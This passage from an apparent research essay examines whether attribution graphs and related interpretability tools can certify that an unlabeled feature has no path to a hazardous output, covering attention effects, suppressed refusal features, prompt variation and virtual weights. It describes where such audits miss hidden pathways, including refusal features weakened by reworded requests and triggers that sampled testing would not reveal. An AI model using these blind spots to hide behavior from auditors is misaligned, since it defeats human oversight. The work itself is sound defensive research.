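The bound shrinks as the replacement score rises, so the obvious remedy is a larger dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues found that adding features greatly improved both scores, but with diminishing returns. Zhuo and colleagues also report that reconstruction keeps improving in a regular way as the dictionary grows or more features are active per token.

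Engels and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a larger dictionary alone will be enough. In the middle layers they studied, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, if the number of active features per token was held fixed. In some other layers it fell a little. The larger autoencoders also mostly had high error on the same tokens as the smaller ones. If this holds for transcoders, a much larger dictionary would reduce the average error but could still fail on a disguised malware request.

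Allowing more features to be active at once reduced the persistent part of the error. Researchers usually avoid this because dense explanations are hard to read, but that matters less to an auditor who needs only an influence score. The result of Der and colleagues suggests that training the dictionary on the kinds of text the audit will use would also help. Adding user turns to the training data cut the error on those turns by almost two thirds at layer 21.

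The auditor can also trace $u$'s effects through the model's own neurons instead of using a dictionary for the rest of the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that a graph with all the MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, since nothing is left to reconstruct. The conservative bound then adds nothing to the score. But the auditor loses the exact linear edges that transcoders provide, because each path now runs through a neuron's nonlinear response, which the attribution method can only approximate. Unless the method also decomposes attention, the graph still treats the attention patterns as fixed.

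## Effects that run through attention patterns

A feature could affect the output by making an attention head attend to a different part of the prompt. Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so even a graph with a perfect dictionary and no error nodes would have no edge for this effect.

### Why the graphs freeze attention

An attention head computes a score for every pair of token positions. The query position $q$ is where information would arrive, and the key position $k$ is where it would come from. If the matrix $W_{QK}$ absorbs the scaling constant, the score is

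$$s_{qk} = \mathbf{x}_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

where $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head writes a weighted sum of content to position $q$:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}_k$ appears here twice, once in the score and once as the content. A feature's effect therefore depends on which other features are active, and there is no obvious way to divide the output among them. If the weights $A_{qk}$ are held constant, the output is linear in the content, so each feature makes a definite contribution.

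Ameisen and colleagues describe it as standard to study first how the model behaves given its attention patterns, and then why it attends where it does. An ordinary attribution graph covers only the first part. The graphs Hanna and Ameisen built for Qwen-3 models in 2026 still make this simplification.

An invented example illustrates how much it can hide. A head at the last token can attend to two earlier positions, which have equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The first position carries content that would add 4 to the logit of the harmful token $H$ if it got all the attention. The second carries nothing relevant. The head therefore adds $0.5 \times 4 = 2.0$ to the logit. Now suppose an unlabeled feature $u$ becomes active on the last token, and its only effect is to add 2 to the first position's score:

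$$A_1 = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 1} \approx 0.88, \qquad z_H \approx 0.88 \times 4 \approx 3.5$$

The feature raises the logit of $H$ by 1.5, which multiplies its odds against any other token by about 4.6. But in the attribution graph for this prompt, the content has an edge of 3.5 to $H$ and $u$ has an edge of zero.

None of the earlier remedies helps here. Skipping the pruning step can't restore an edge that the program never computed. The conservative bound for error nodes has no effect when there are no error nodes. The replacement score can still be 1.0, because the content accounts for everything that entered the logit.

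A feature can also suppress a hazardous output in this way. If $u$ added 2 to the second position's score instead, the first position's weight would fall to 0.12 and the logit to about 0.5. Switching $u$ off would raise the logit back to 2.0, but the edge would again be zero.

The gap also breaks any longer path at the step where it goes through an attention score. If $u$ activates a feature $m$, and $m$ steers attention, the graph has the edge from $u$ to $m$ but no path from $m$ to $H$.

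### Prompts on which attention did the work

Effects that run through attention patterns occur in many real prompts. In the graph for the "DAG" acronym, for example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly by influencing attention patterns.

In other cases, the researchers call the graph essentially useless. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for "Sally" on the earlier token to the output. These edges correctly show that the model copied the name, but not why it copied *that* word. The usual explanation is *induction*, in which an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. The second "Aunt" matters because it directs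 attention to the word after the first "Aunt", and the graph omits this. Older methods could explain induction in very small models, so the researchers admit that their graphs could be seen as a step backward here.

A multiple-choice question is more worrying for an auditor because the graph omitted how the model worked out the correct answer. Asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answered "B". The graph attributed this mostly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The researchers investigated further and found three features that are active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

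Suppose a prompt contains a harmless document and dangerous instructions, and one feature determines which of them the model copies from. The graph would trace the dangerous output to the instructions, but the feature that selected them might have no significant path to that output.

### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a method for explaining the scores themselves. It relies on the fact that a score is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in the query vector when the key vector is fixed, and vice versa. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ times their activations $a_i$, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

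$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\;\mathbf{v}_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. The terms, called *QK attributions*, add up exactly to the score. In the invented example, $u$ would be on the query side of one or more pairs that together contribute 2 to the score.

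An auditor also needs to know which heads to examine. For this, Kamath and colleagues calculate *head loadings*, which split the attention part of an edge between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ among the heads $h$ that carry it:

$$a_s\, a_t \left(\mathbf{v}_t^{T}\, O_h V_h\, \mathbf{v}_s\right) A_h(p_s, p_t)$$

Here $O_hV_h$ is the head's OV matrix, and $A_h(p_s,p_t)$ is the attention weight between the positions of the two features.

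Head loadings are hard to compute in an ordinary transcoder graph because one edge can pass through a chain of heads in several layers. With 16 heads per layer and ten layers between two features, there are 17 options at each layer (one of the heads or the residual stream) and about two trillion possible chains, before counting positions. The researchers avoided this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They tried two methods that kept more of the transcoder setup, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions, so they used residual-stream autoencoders despite the loss of linearity.

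With these tools, the researchers found two steps in the "Aunt Sally" case. First, heads at the earlier "Sally" token attended to "Aunt", because query features for first names interacted with key features for titles that precede a name. This marked the "Sally" token as the name of an aunt. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of the important heads, without changing the features' other effects, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. A feature can therefore determine the answer purely through attention scores.

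In the multiple-choice case, the important heads tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features at all times, and more strongly when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers confirmed this by intervening only on the key side, where they suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C.

Haiku answers "Yes" to the prompt "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when the color is red. Tracing back through the edges, the researchers reached fairly generic features on the word "banana" in both cases, and differences between these features didn't explain the different answers. However, the edges ran through different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits and another group when it doesn't, so the color affects the answer by changing which heads attend to "banana". Strengthening one "red"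 feature and weakening one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads changed "Yes" to "No", even at moderate strengths. An auditor who followed only the edges would have traced the information to "banana" but missed the color features that decided the answer.

### What the attributions leave out

QK attributions explain a position's score, but the attention it gets also depends on every other position's score. If $u$ adds 2 to all the scores, the attention pattern stays the same. A position can also gain attention without any increase in its own score if other positions' scores fall.

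In *HeadVis*, a paper on a tool for inspecting attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a Haiku head that seems to attend to the odd one out by suppressing attention to the other items. They generated 185 sentences stating that five cities were all in a certain country, although one of the five was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. After subtracting the averages, the country's query vector pointed away from the key vectors of its own cities, with a mean cosine similarity of $-0.47$, and was almost unrelated to those of foreign cities ($+0.01$). An auditor who looked up the attributions for the foreign city would find little there, because the decisive contributions are at the positions of the other four cities. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions for every position, but they have no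 automatic way of finding the negative ones that matter.

The dictionary's errors also reappear, now on both sides of each pair. In the multiple-choice case, the researchers could trace how the "correct answer" features arise only part of the way, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

Heads can also compensate for one another. To remove induction in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. If so, an auditor who removes a feature's effect on a single head may see no change in the output, even though the feature has a large effect across all the heads together.

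Finally, there are many pairs. With 100 active features at each position, plus the bias and the error, one score has more than 10,000 terms, and every head has a score for every pair of positions. Training a model to attend more sparsely leaves far fewer terms, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found with GPT-2, but an auditor usually has to work with the model as it is. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which queries and keys are compared into a few interpretable parts. High scores arise when features of the query and the key line up within one of these parts.

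Studying each head separately may be a mistake. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for attention layers in which every feature could use its own mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that models spread a single attention behavior over several heads, much as they spread features over neurons. A feature could therefore have a small effect on the attention scores of each of ten heads but a large effect overall.

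### Replacing the attention layers as well

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, do for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP layers. Their low-rank sparse attention, or *Lorsa*, replaces a layer's few heads with thousands of simpler ones and trains them to reproduce the layer's output. Each Lorsa head reads a single direction from the residual stream and writes a single direction back, so one number describes its activity at position $i$:

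$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is what the head reads at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is its attention weight. Only the heads with the largest $z_i$ stay active on each token.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Separate attention patterns | Active Lorsa heads per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

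The fourth column is much smaller than the third because Lorsa heads share QK circuits in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. He et al. simplified only what each head copies. When they made the QK circuits smaller than the original ones, performance dropped sharply, which suggests that where a head attends depends on many directions at once. If an auditor explains why one Lorsa head attends somewhere, the same explanation applies to dozens of other heads in its group, some of which may have no clear connection to it.

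In one comparison, Lorsa left 12.4% of the variance in the attention output unexplained when its QK circuits were fixed to the model's own. The figure was 11.2% when they started from the model's circuits and could change during training, and 11.3% when they started from random values. The differences are small, but Lorsa did better when its attention patterns could differ from the model's. Explaining why a Lorsa head attends to a token is therefore not quite the same as explaining why the model does. A feature could affect where the original head attends but have little effect on its replacement.

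He et al. found that Lorsa's errors tend to occur on the same layers and tokens as those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same attention outputs, and to point in similar directions. Comparing the two methods would therefore reveal less missing computation than one might expect. Their early attempts to find Lorsa heads that affect one another's queries or keys, which is how the two steps of induction are connected, also failed.

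OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, added Lorsa heads to transcoder graphs as attention nodes. The group calls the combination a *complete replacement model*. In the graphs that Lin and colleagues describe, clicking on a Lorsa node shows two lists of features that explain its attention. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, one list ranks individual features by their total contribution and the other ranks pairs of query and key features. Neuronpedia labels the attention dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B as having 16,000 heads per layer, 64 of them active.

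In the invented example, $u$ should now appear in the list of features that explain why a Lorsa head attended to the first position. This is an improvement on a graph that omits $u$ entirely. But the auditor has to check that list, because an influence score computed from the content edges would still be zero. Replacing the attention layers also adds a source of error. The frozen heads in an ordinary graph copy content exactly, but any part of the attention output that Lorsa misses has to go into an error node.

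### Attention checks for a single feature

An auditor who wants to clear one feature doesn't need the full list of pairs. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be everything that $u$ has contributed to the residual stream at the query position by the time a head reads it. The total contribution of $u$ to a score is then

$$\Delta s_{qk} = \mathbf{d}^{T}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

Because $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the actual residual stream vector, the result already includes every feature at the key position and whatever the dictionary missed there, so the auditor doesn't have to enumerate feature pairs or account separately for dictionary errors on the key side. The auditor then swaps the query and key roles to find what $u$ contributes as part of the key. If $u$ is present at both positions, it's simplest to recompute the whole score without it.

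The vector $\mathbf{d}$ must include copies of $u$'s output that earlier heads have moved to other positions. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to that "a" from an earlier word, and the later head responded to a mention of a different African country. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. An auditor who checked only the tokens where the Zambia features first arose would have missed this effect.

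The next step is to recompute the softmax without $u$'s contribution. Gradients can estimate the effect for every head in one backward pass, but they are inaccurate when attention is close to 0 or 1. In the first example, the gradient estimate of $u$'s effect on the logit is 0.84, but the true effect is 1.52. If $u$ added 6 to the score instead of 2, the first position would get 99.8% of the attention. Removing $u$ would then lower the logit by 1.99, but the gradient estimate would be only 0.06, so the features that steer attention most strongly can look the most harmless.

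There is also a simple upper limit on what $u$ can do through the attention pattern of one head. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the largest and smallest amounts that $u$ adds to the scores at one query position. Let $c_k$ be what the content at position $k$ would add to $H$'s logit with full attention. Adding $u$ multiplies the odds of attending to any given set of positions by a factor between $e^{-\delta}$ and $e^{\delta}$. The largest possible change in their combined weight is then $\tanh(\delta/4)$, so

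$$|\Delta z_H| \le (c_{\max} - c_{\min})\,\tanh(\delta/4)$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 2 and the limit is $4 \times \tanh(0.5) \approx 1.85$, a little above the true effect. If $\delta$ were 0.01, the limit would be 0.01. The limit depends only on differences in what $u$ adds to the scores, so a feature that raises all the scores equally correctly gets a limit of zero. The limit also holds whatever the other features contribute to the scores, while one calculated from a single attention pattern might not.

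The limit is weak because it applies to only one head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. If each head's limit were 0.01, the combined limit would be about 10 at a single query position, which is far too loose to clear a feature. The auditor would have to calculate the actual changes for most heads and add them up, with their signs. This would also catch a behavior spread over several heads.

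These calculations cover only the direct effect on $H$. A change in attention can also activate a feature that affects $H$ later, or steer another head. To trace these effects, the auditor could add an edge from $u$ to every feature whose input changes when the softmax is recomputed. The edges into a feature would then no longer add up to its pre-activation, because the content's edges already account for all of it. In the example, the content's edge of 3.5 and the new edge of 1.5 from $u$ would add up to 5.0, although the logit is 3.5. This mismatch is awkward when explaining an output but acceptable in an audit, where the purpose is to avoid missing a path. Compensation by later heads is harder to calculate, and the auditor would probably have to run the model with and without $u$ to detect it.

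The starting point also matters, because a search that starts from $H$ can miss an effect of $u$. In such a search, the auditor would use head loadings to pick out the heads that carry dangerous content, then look for $u$ among the features that influence those heads' attention. A head loading is proportional to the attention weight, so a head that currently gives the dangerous content almost no attention has a loading near zero and drops out of the search. If $u$ is what keeps that attention low, the auditor will find this only by starting from $u$ and checking every head that reads from it.

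## From one prompt to other inputs

Even a graph with no error nodes and a full account of attention would describe the model's computation on only one prompt. An auditor wants to clear a feature for every input the model might receive, so the argument also has to hold for prompts outside the audit.

### What belongs to the prompt

Some of what goes into a graph is the same for every input: the encoder and decoder vectors, the features' thresholds, and the weight matrices of the attention heads and the unembedding. Everything else comes from one run of the model.

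| Part of the graph | What another prompt can change |
|---|---|
| Feature nodes | Which features are active, and on which tokens |
| Activations | The strength of each feature's outgoing edges |
| Attention patterns | Which positions exchange information, and how much |
| Normalization denominators | The scale of the edges |
| Error nodes | The size and direction of what the dictionary missed |
| Target | Which output tokens get nodes, and whether a given token would begin a harmful answer at all |

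*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to an open model that also takes images as input, and drops edges below a fixed size. An edge's size is proportional to the activity of the feature it starts from, so the same connection can be kept on one prompt and dropped on another.

For a no-path argument, the set of active features matters most, because a path can appear when an intermediate feature switches on. Take the toy graph again, with a threshold of 1.9 for $m$, and compare two prompts that differ only in whether the known feature $b$ is active:

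| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of $u$ to $m$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of $b$ to $m$ | 0 | 1.8 |
| State of $m$ | Inactive | Active |
| Influence of $u$ on $H$ | 0 | 0.05 |
| Drop in $H$'s logit if $u$ is removed | 0 | 1.0 |

An auditor who saw only the first prompt would find no path from $u$ to $H$, which is correct for that prompt. A more active $u$ would hardly help the auditor find one, since $u$ would have to be almost ten times as strong to switch on $m$ without $b$.

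### Features that are inactive because of other features

A graph has no nodes for inactive features, and nearly all features are inactive on any given prompt. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) reports that about 99% were inactive in the dictionaries it studied. Most of these features probably don't matter, because nothing in the prompt drives them. But some are inactive because other features suppress them, and their inactivity can be the reason for the model's answer.

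Ameisen and colleagues describe a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. A prompt about Michael Jordan activates the known-entity features and the model answers, while a prompt about the invented "Michael Batkin" leaves the "can't answer" features on. To explain why the model makes up facts about a stranger, researchers need to know what switched the "can't answer" features off, but the graph for the made-up answer doesn't include them. A known-entity feature that wrongly activates could therefore cause a false answer along a path that the graph omits.

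The same thing could happen with a refusal feature $c$. Suppose its threshold is 1.0, the rest of the network adds 3.0 to its pre-activation, and $u$ subtracts 2.5. The pre-activation is then 0.5, so $c$ stays inactive. By suppressing $c$, $u$ has allowed a harmful answer, but the graph contains no path from $u$ through $c$ to $H$.

Suppose instead that $c$ would promote $H$. Then $u$ suppresses the hazardous behavior, and again the graph has no path. An auditor who calls $u$ benign is right that its activity does no harm here. But a developer who concluded that $u$ has nothing to do with $H$ might delete it to shrink the model, or might not worry if further training weakened it. Either change could switch $c$ on. An auditor should therefore report a protective feature as protective, since "benign" suggests that nobody needs to preserve it.

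Swain and Dutta looked for protective features in five small open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Their score for a feature multiplies three quantities: how strongly prompts drive it, how strongly other active features suppress it, and how often the model stops refusing when the feature is off. They also compared requests that a model had refused with reworded versions that it answered. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features they examined were 18% to 60% less active on the reworded versions and were suppressed 1.9 to 3.3 times as strongly. Interventions on the suppressing features had much more effect than similar interventions on random features, which supports a causal link.

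Among the three models compared this way, the largest average drop was 80%. These features weakened but did not drop to zero, so an attribution graph could still include them.

Another problem is that Swain and Dutta compute drive from the whole residual stream, which already includes whatever the suppressors wrote. A fully suppressed feature will therefore seem to have little driving it and will get a low score. An auditor should add the suppression back before concluding that nothing drives a feature. The auditor also can't recognize protective features by the direction they write in. In Qwen3-8B, switching off the highest-scoring features made the model refuse less, even though those features pointed away from refusal.

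### Searching for suppressed features

Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features with *contrastive pairs*. They compared prompts about known and unknown entities and focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works when researchers already suspect what matters and can vary it. They can then add the inactive feature to the graph by hand, but they lose some of the graph method's main advantage, the ability to explore without a hypothesis.

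For a search that needs no hypothesis, the researchers suggest looking for inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active. They raise this as a possibility and don't test it. For a single feature $u$, though, the calculation is simple. An inactive feature $c$ still has a pre-activation $h_c$, and removing $u$ takes away the edge $E_{u\to c}$. With attention and the other features held fixed, $c$ switches on if

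$$h_c \le \theta_c < h_c - E_{u\to c}$$

where $\theta_c$ is its threshold. In the example above, $0.5 \le 1.0 < 3.0$, so $c$ qualifies. Each edge takes one dot product, so checking every inactive feature takes about as much work as running the transcoder's encoders a second time. The auditor can then trace from each feature on the list to $H$ as if it were active.

The search can fail when several features suppress the same feature. If another feature also subtracted 2.5 from $c$, the pre-activation would be $-2.0$. Removing $u$ would raise it only to 0.5, which is still below the threshold. The auditor would have to test features in pairs, and 235 active features on one token form about 27,000 pairs. Protective features can overlap in a similar way. When Swain and Dutta restored a single suppressed feature, the model rarely went back to refusing, which suggests that refusal depends on several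 features.

### How much circuits change between prompts

A few graphs would be enough if the circuit for a task hardly changed from prompt to prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit changes, using ACC++, a method that traces a separate circuit for each prompt. It starts from the components that write directly to the answer and works backward, identifying which earlier outputs made each attention head attend where it did. This takes one run of the model and no transcoders.

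The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Franco and colleagues varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of names, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of small clusters that matched the wording.

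Both clusters in GPT-2 used the same head to copy the name, but the signals that directed its attention were very different. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the recipient's name came first, this cue wasn't available, and the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A feature that carried the "second item" cue could therefore have a strong path to the answer for one order of names and none for the other.

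The circuit can also depend on the language of the prompt. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for different languages shared components but often used different signals within them, so an audit that used only English prompts could miss some of these signals. This evidence is limited because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, and because language models wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals.

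Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured consistency on a larger scale, with 1,000 examples for each of six tasks in five models. For each example, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores as the circuit, then calculated what share of those units also appeared in at least half of the task's other circuits. The median share was 88.6% for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% for individual neurons.

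Dictionary features behaved much more like neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for sparse autoencoder features was 17.3%, ranging from 41% for addition to between 2% and 5% for Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. A dictionary four times as large did not improve consistency on the three tasks tested. Some of this variation is harmless, since two addition problems contain different numbers and will activate different number features. But the variation means that a feature's absence from one example's circuit is weak evidence about the next example.

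The features that recur may also be the less important ones. Li and Subramani removed all 256 features that appeared in at least half of the circuits for the task of naming the recipient, and the model still got every answer right. When they instead removed each example's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, which means its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example.

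An auditor who uses a larger dictionary to shrink the error nodes may need more prompts to see everything a concept's features do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

Graphs for detecting a concept seem to have more in common. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* pooled graphs from 100 prompts for each of four concepts in Gemma-2-2B. Most of each graph varied between prompts, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. But the most important toxicity feature appeared in only about half of the prompts, so an auditor who examined a single prompt would have about an even chance of missing it.

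In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that different circuits can perform the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a simple copying task, using groups of tokens that differed in how common they were in the training data. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same group of tokens gave different circuits. The researchers suggest that the model has redundant routes and that the search algorithm chooses among them more or less arbitrarily.

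This makes the disagreement between circuits less alarming for someone who wants to understand the copying task, but it doesn't help the no-path argument. If the search discards working routes, a connection missing from the circuit may still be able to carry the behavior. Unpruned attribution graphs avoid this problem because they don't involve such a search. The study also didn't test whether individual features within a component specialize, which an auditor would need to know.

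### Auditing with many prompts

The simplest remedy is to build graphs for the prompts on which $u$ is most active. The auditor can then report, for example, that $u$ never had an influence above 0.01 on $H$ in the 200 passages where it was most active. This is much better evidence than a graph for one arbitrary prompt, where $u$ might be only weakly active. But strong activity isn't enough, because the path from $u$ in the toy example also needs $b$, and the passages that activate $u$ most strongly may never activate $b$.

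The auditor should therefore add passages where $u$ is only moderately active and the context varies, including some where a harmful answer is plausible. If $n$ passages drawn at random contain no strong path, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that strong paths occur in fewer than about $3/n$ of similar passages. A model may also respond to a trigger that testing does not reveal.

When a hazardous prompt is paired with an otherwise similar harmless one, the features active on only one of them are good candidates for the intermediate or suppressed features that a single graph would miss. The auditor can add these features to both graphs and check whether $u$ promotes or suppresses them. Finding neither would support the claim that, in these pairs, $u$ had no significant effect on any of the features that distinguished the hazardous prompt from the harmless one. This claim covers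 only the differences the auditor thought to include, and the auditor would still miss a protective feature that is suppressed on both prompts.

Comparisons between graphs also need a baseline. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and compared the graphs before and after. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graph counted as new. When they ignored changes no larger than those seen on control prompts about other facts, 14.0% of the graph still counted as changed. They changed the model and kept the prompt fixed, but comparisons between prompts need a baseline too. Before an auditor attributes a difference to the hazard, it's worth checking how much the graphs for two harmless prompts differ.

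A third option is to pool the graphs. Friedman and Song released a tool that combines a feature's scores over rephrasings of the same fact, though they did not evaluate it. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. That makes sense for finding the usual mechanism, but an auditor is looking for exceptions. If $u$ has an influence of 0.5 on one prompt out of 100 and none on the others, its average influence is 0.005, and a rule that keeps only common paths would drop the path from $u$. The auditor should report the maximum over the 100 prompts, 0.5, and the prompt that produced it, so that others can check the result.

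Stability guarantees can mislead in the same way. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search for a circuit on many random subsamples of a dataset, then marks each component as in, out or undecided. A component marked "in" or "out" is guaranteed to keep its mark if someone changes up to a certain number of examples. A component certified "out" would therefore keep that mark even if someone added a few prompts on which it was decisive. The certificate shows that the mark is stable, but an auditor can't use it to rule out that the component matters on rare prompts.

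*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a stronger guarantee that covers every input in a continuous region around a set of chosen examples. Throughout the region, the circuit's output must stay within a fixed tolerance of the full model's, even when everything outside the circuit is held at constant values. If $u$ were outside such a circuit, the auditor could say that the model doesn't need $u$ to vary to produce roughly its usual output anywhere in the region. For a language model, however, a small region around one prompt's embeddings may contain no other real text, so even a slight rewording could fall outside the guarantee.

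## Reading connections from the weights

A model's weights are the same for every input, so a claim about every possible input would be easier to defend if it rested on them. If the weights ruled out any path from an unlabeled feature to a hazardous output, the auditor wouldn't have to worry about which prompts to trace.

### Virtual weights between features

An edge in an attribution graph combines what stays in the residual stream with what attention heads copy between positions. Only the part that stays has a fixed strength, which is the virtual weight between source $s$ and target $t$:

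$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} \Big\rangle$$

On any prompt, the source adds $a_s V_{st}$ to the target's pre-activation by this route, apart from the rescaling that normalization applies.

An auditor can calculate all the virtual weights of a single feature quickly. With a dictionary of 30 million features, this takes at most 30 million dot products, whereas mapping every pair would take about 450 trillion.

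Hardly any of these products are zero, because the features share a small space, and the accidental overlaps can be large. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. Among 30 million features, chance alone would give about 80,000 a virtual weight more than three times that size. Trained features aren't random directions, so the true numbers will differ, but a large virtual weight is weak evidence of a connection that the model uses.

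Ameisen and colleagues found this with a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to it were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. The researchers attribute such connections to *interference weights*, which are virtual weights that exist only because of this crowding and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, produced interference deliberately. Their simplest model has to copy 100 features through a space of only 20 dimensions:

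$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}W x + b)$$

Ideally, $W^TW$ would connect each feature only to itself, but it also contains many connections between different features, called interference weights. The researchers trained a second copy of the model from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

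An auditor cannot always filter out interference weights by ignoring everything below some size, because useful weights and interference weights can overlap in size. Olah and colleagues found this overlap in a second toy model, which they built with a more complicated set of correct connections. They had already seen it in a real one-layer language model, for a feature that responds to text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits.

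### Filtering by co-activation

A virtual weight affects the model only when its source feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text. Their simpler measure is *expected residual attribution*, or ERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, so ERA is the average contribution over all tokens, counting only those on which the target is active. Weak activity is often hard to interpret, so a second measure, *target-weighted* ERA or TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

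$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. Another game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated concepts dropped out.

For an audit, TWERA has an advantage over ERA because it divides by the target's average activity, so a connection doesn't score lower just because its target is rare. Suppose a hazard feature is active on one token in a million. The unlabeled feature $u$ is active on a tenth of those tokens, with an activation of 2, and its virtual weight to the hazard feature is 3. Suppose also that two ordinary features are connected by a weight of 0.01. The source again has an activation of 2, the target is active on one token in 20, and the two are active together on one token in 100.

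| Connection | Contribution when both are active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ to the hazard feature | 6 | 0.0000006 | 0.6 |
| Between the ordinary features | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |

ERA ranks the dangerous connection more than 300 times lower than the ordinary one, and TWERA ranks it 150 times higher.

But both measures are zero if the two features are never active on the same token in the sample. Although the virtual weight is the same for every input, filtering by either measure makes the audit depend on a sample of inputs again, which the auditor was trying to avoid. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier for audit prompts, two features that are never active together in a billion tokens could still be active together on 3,000 of a trillion similar tokens, and an attacker's prompts may not resemble the sample at all.

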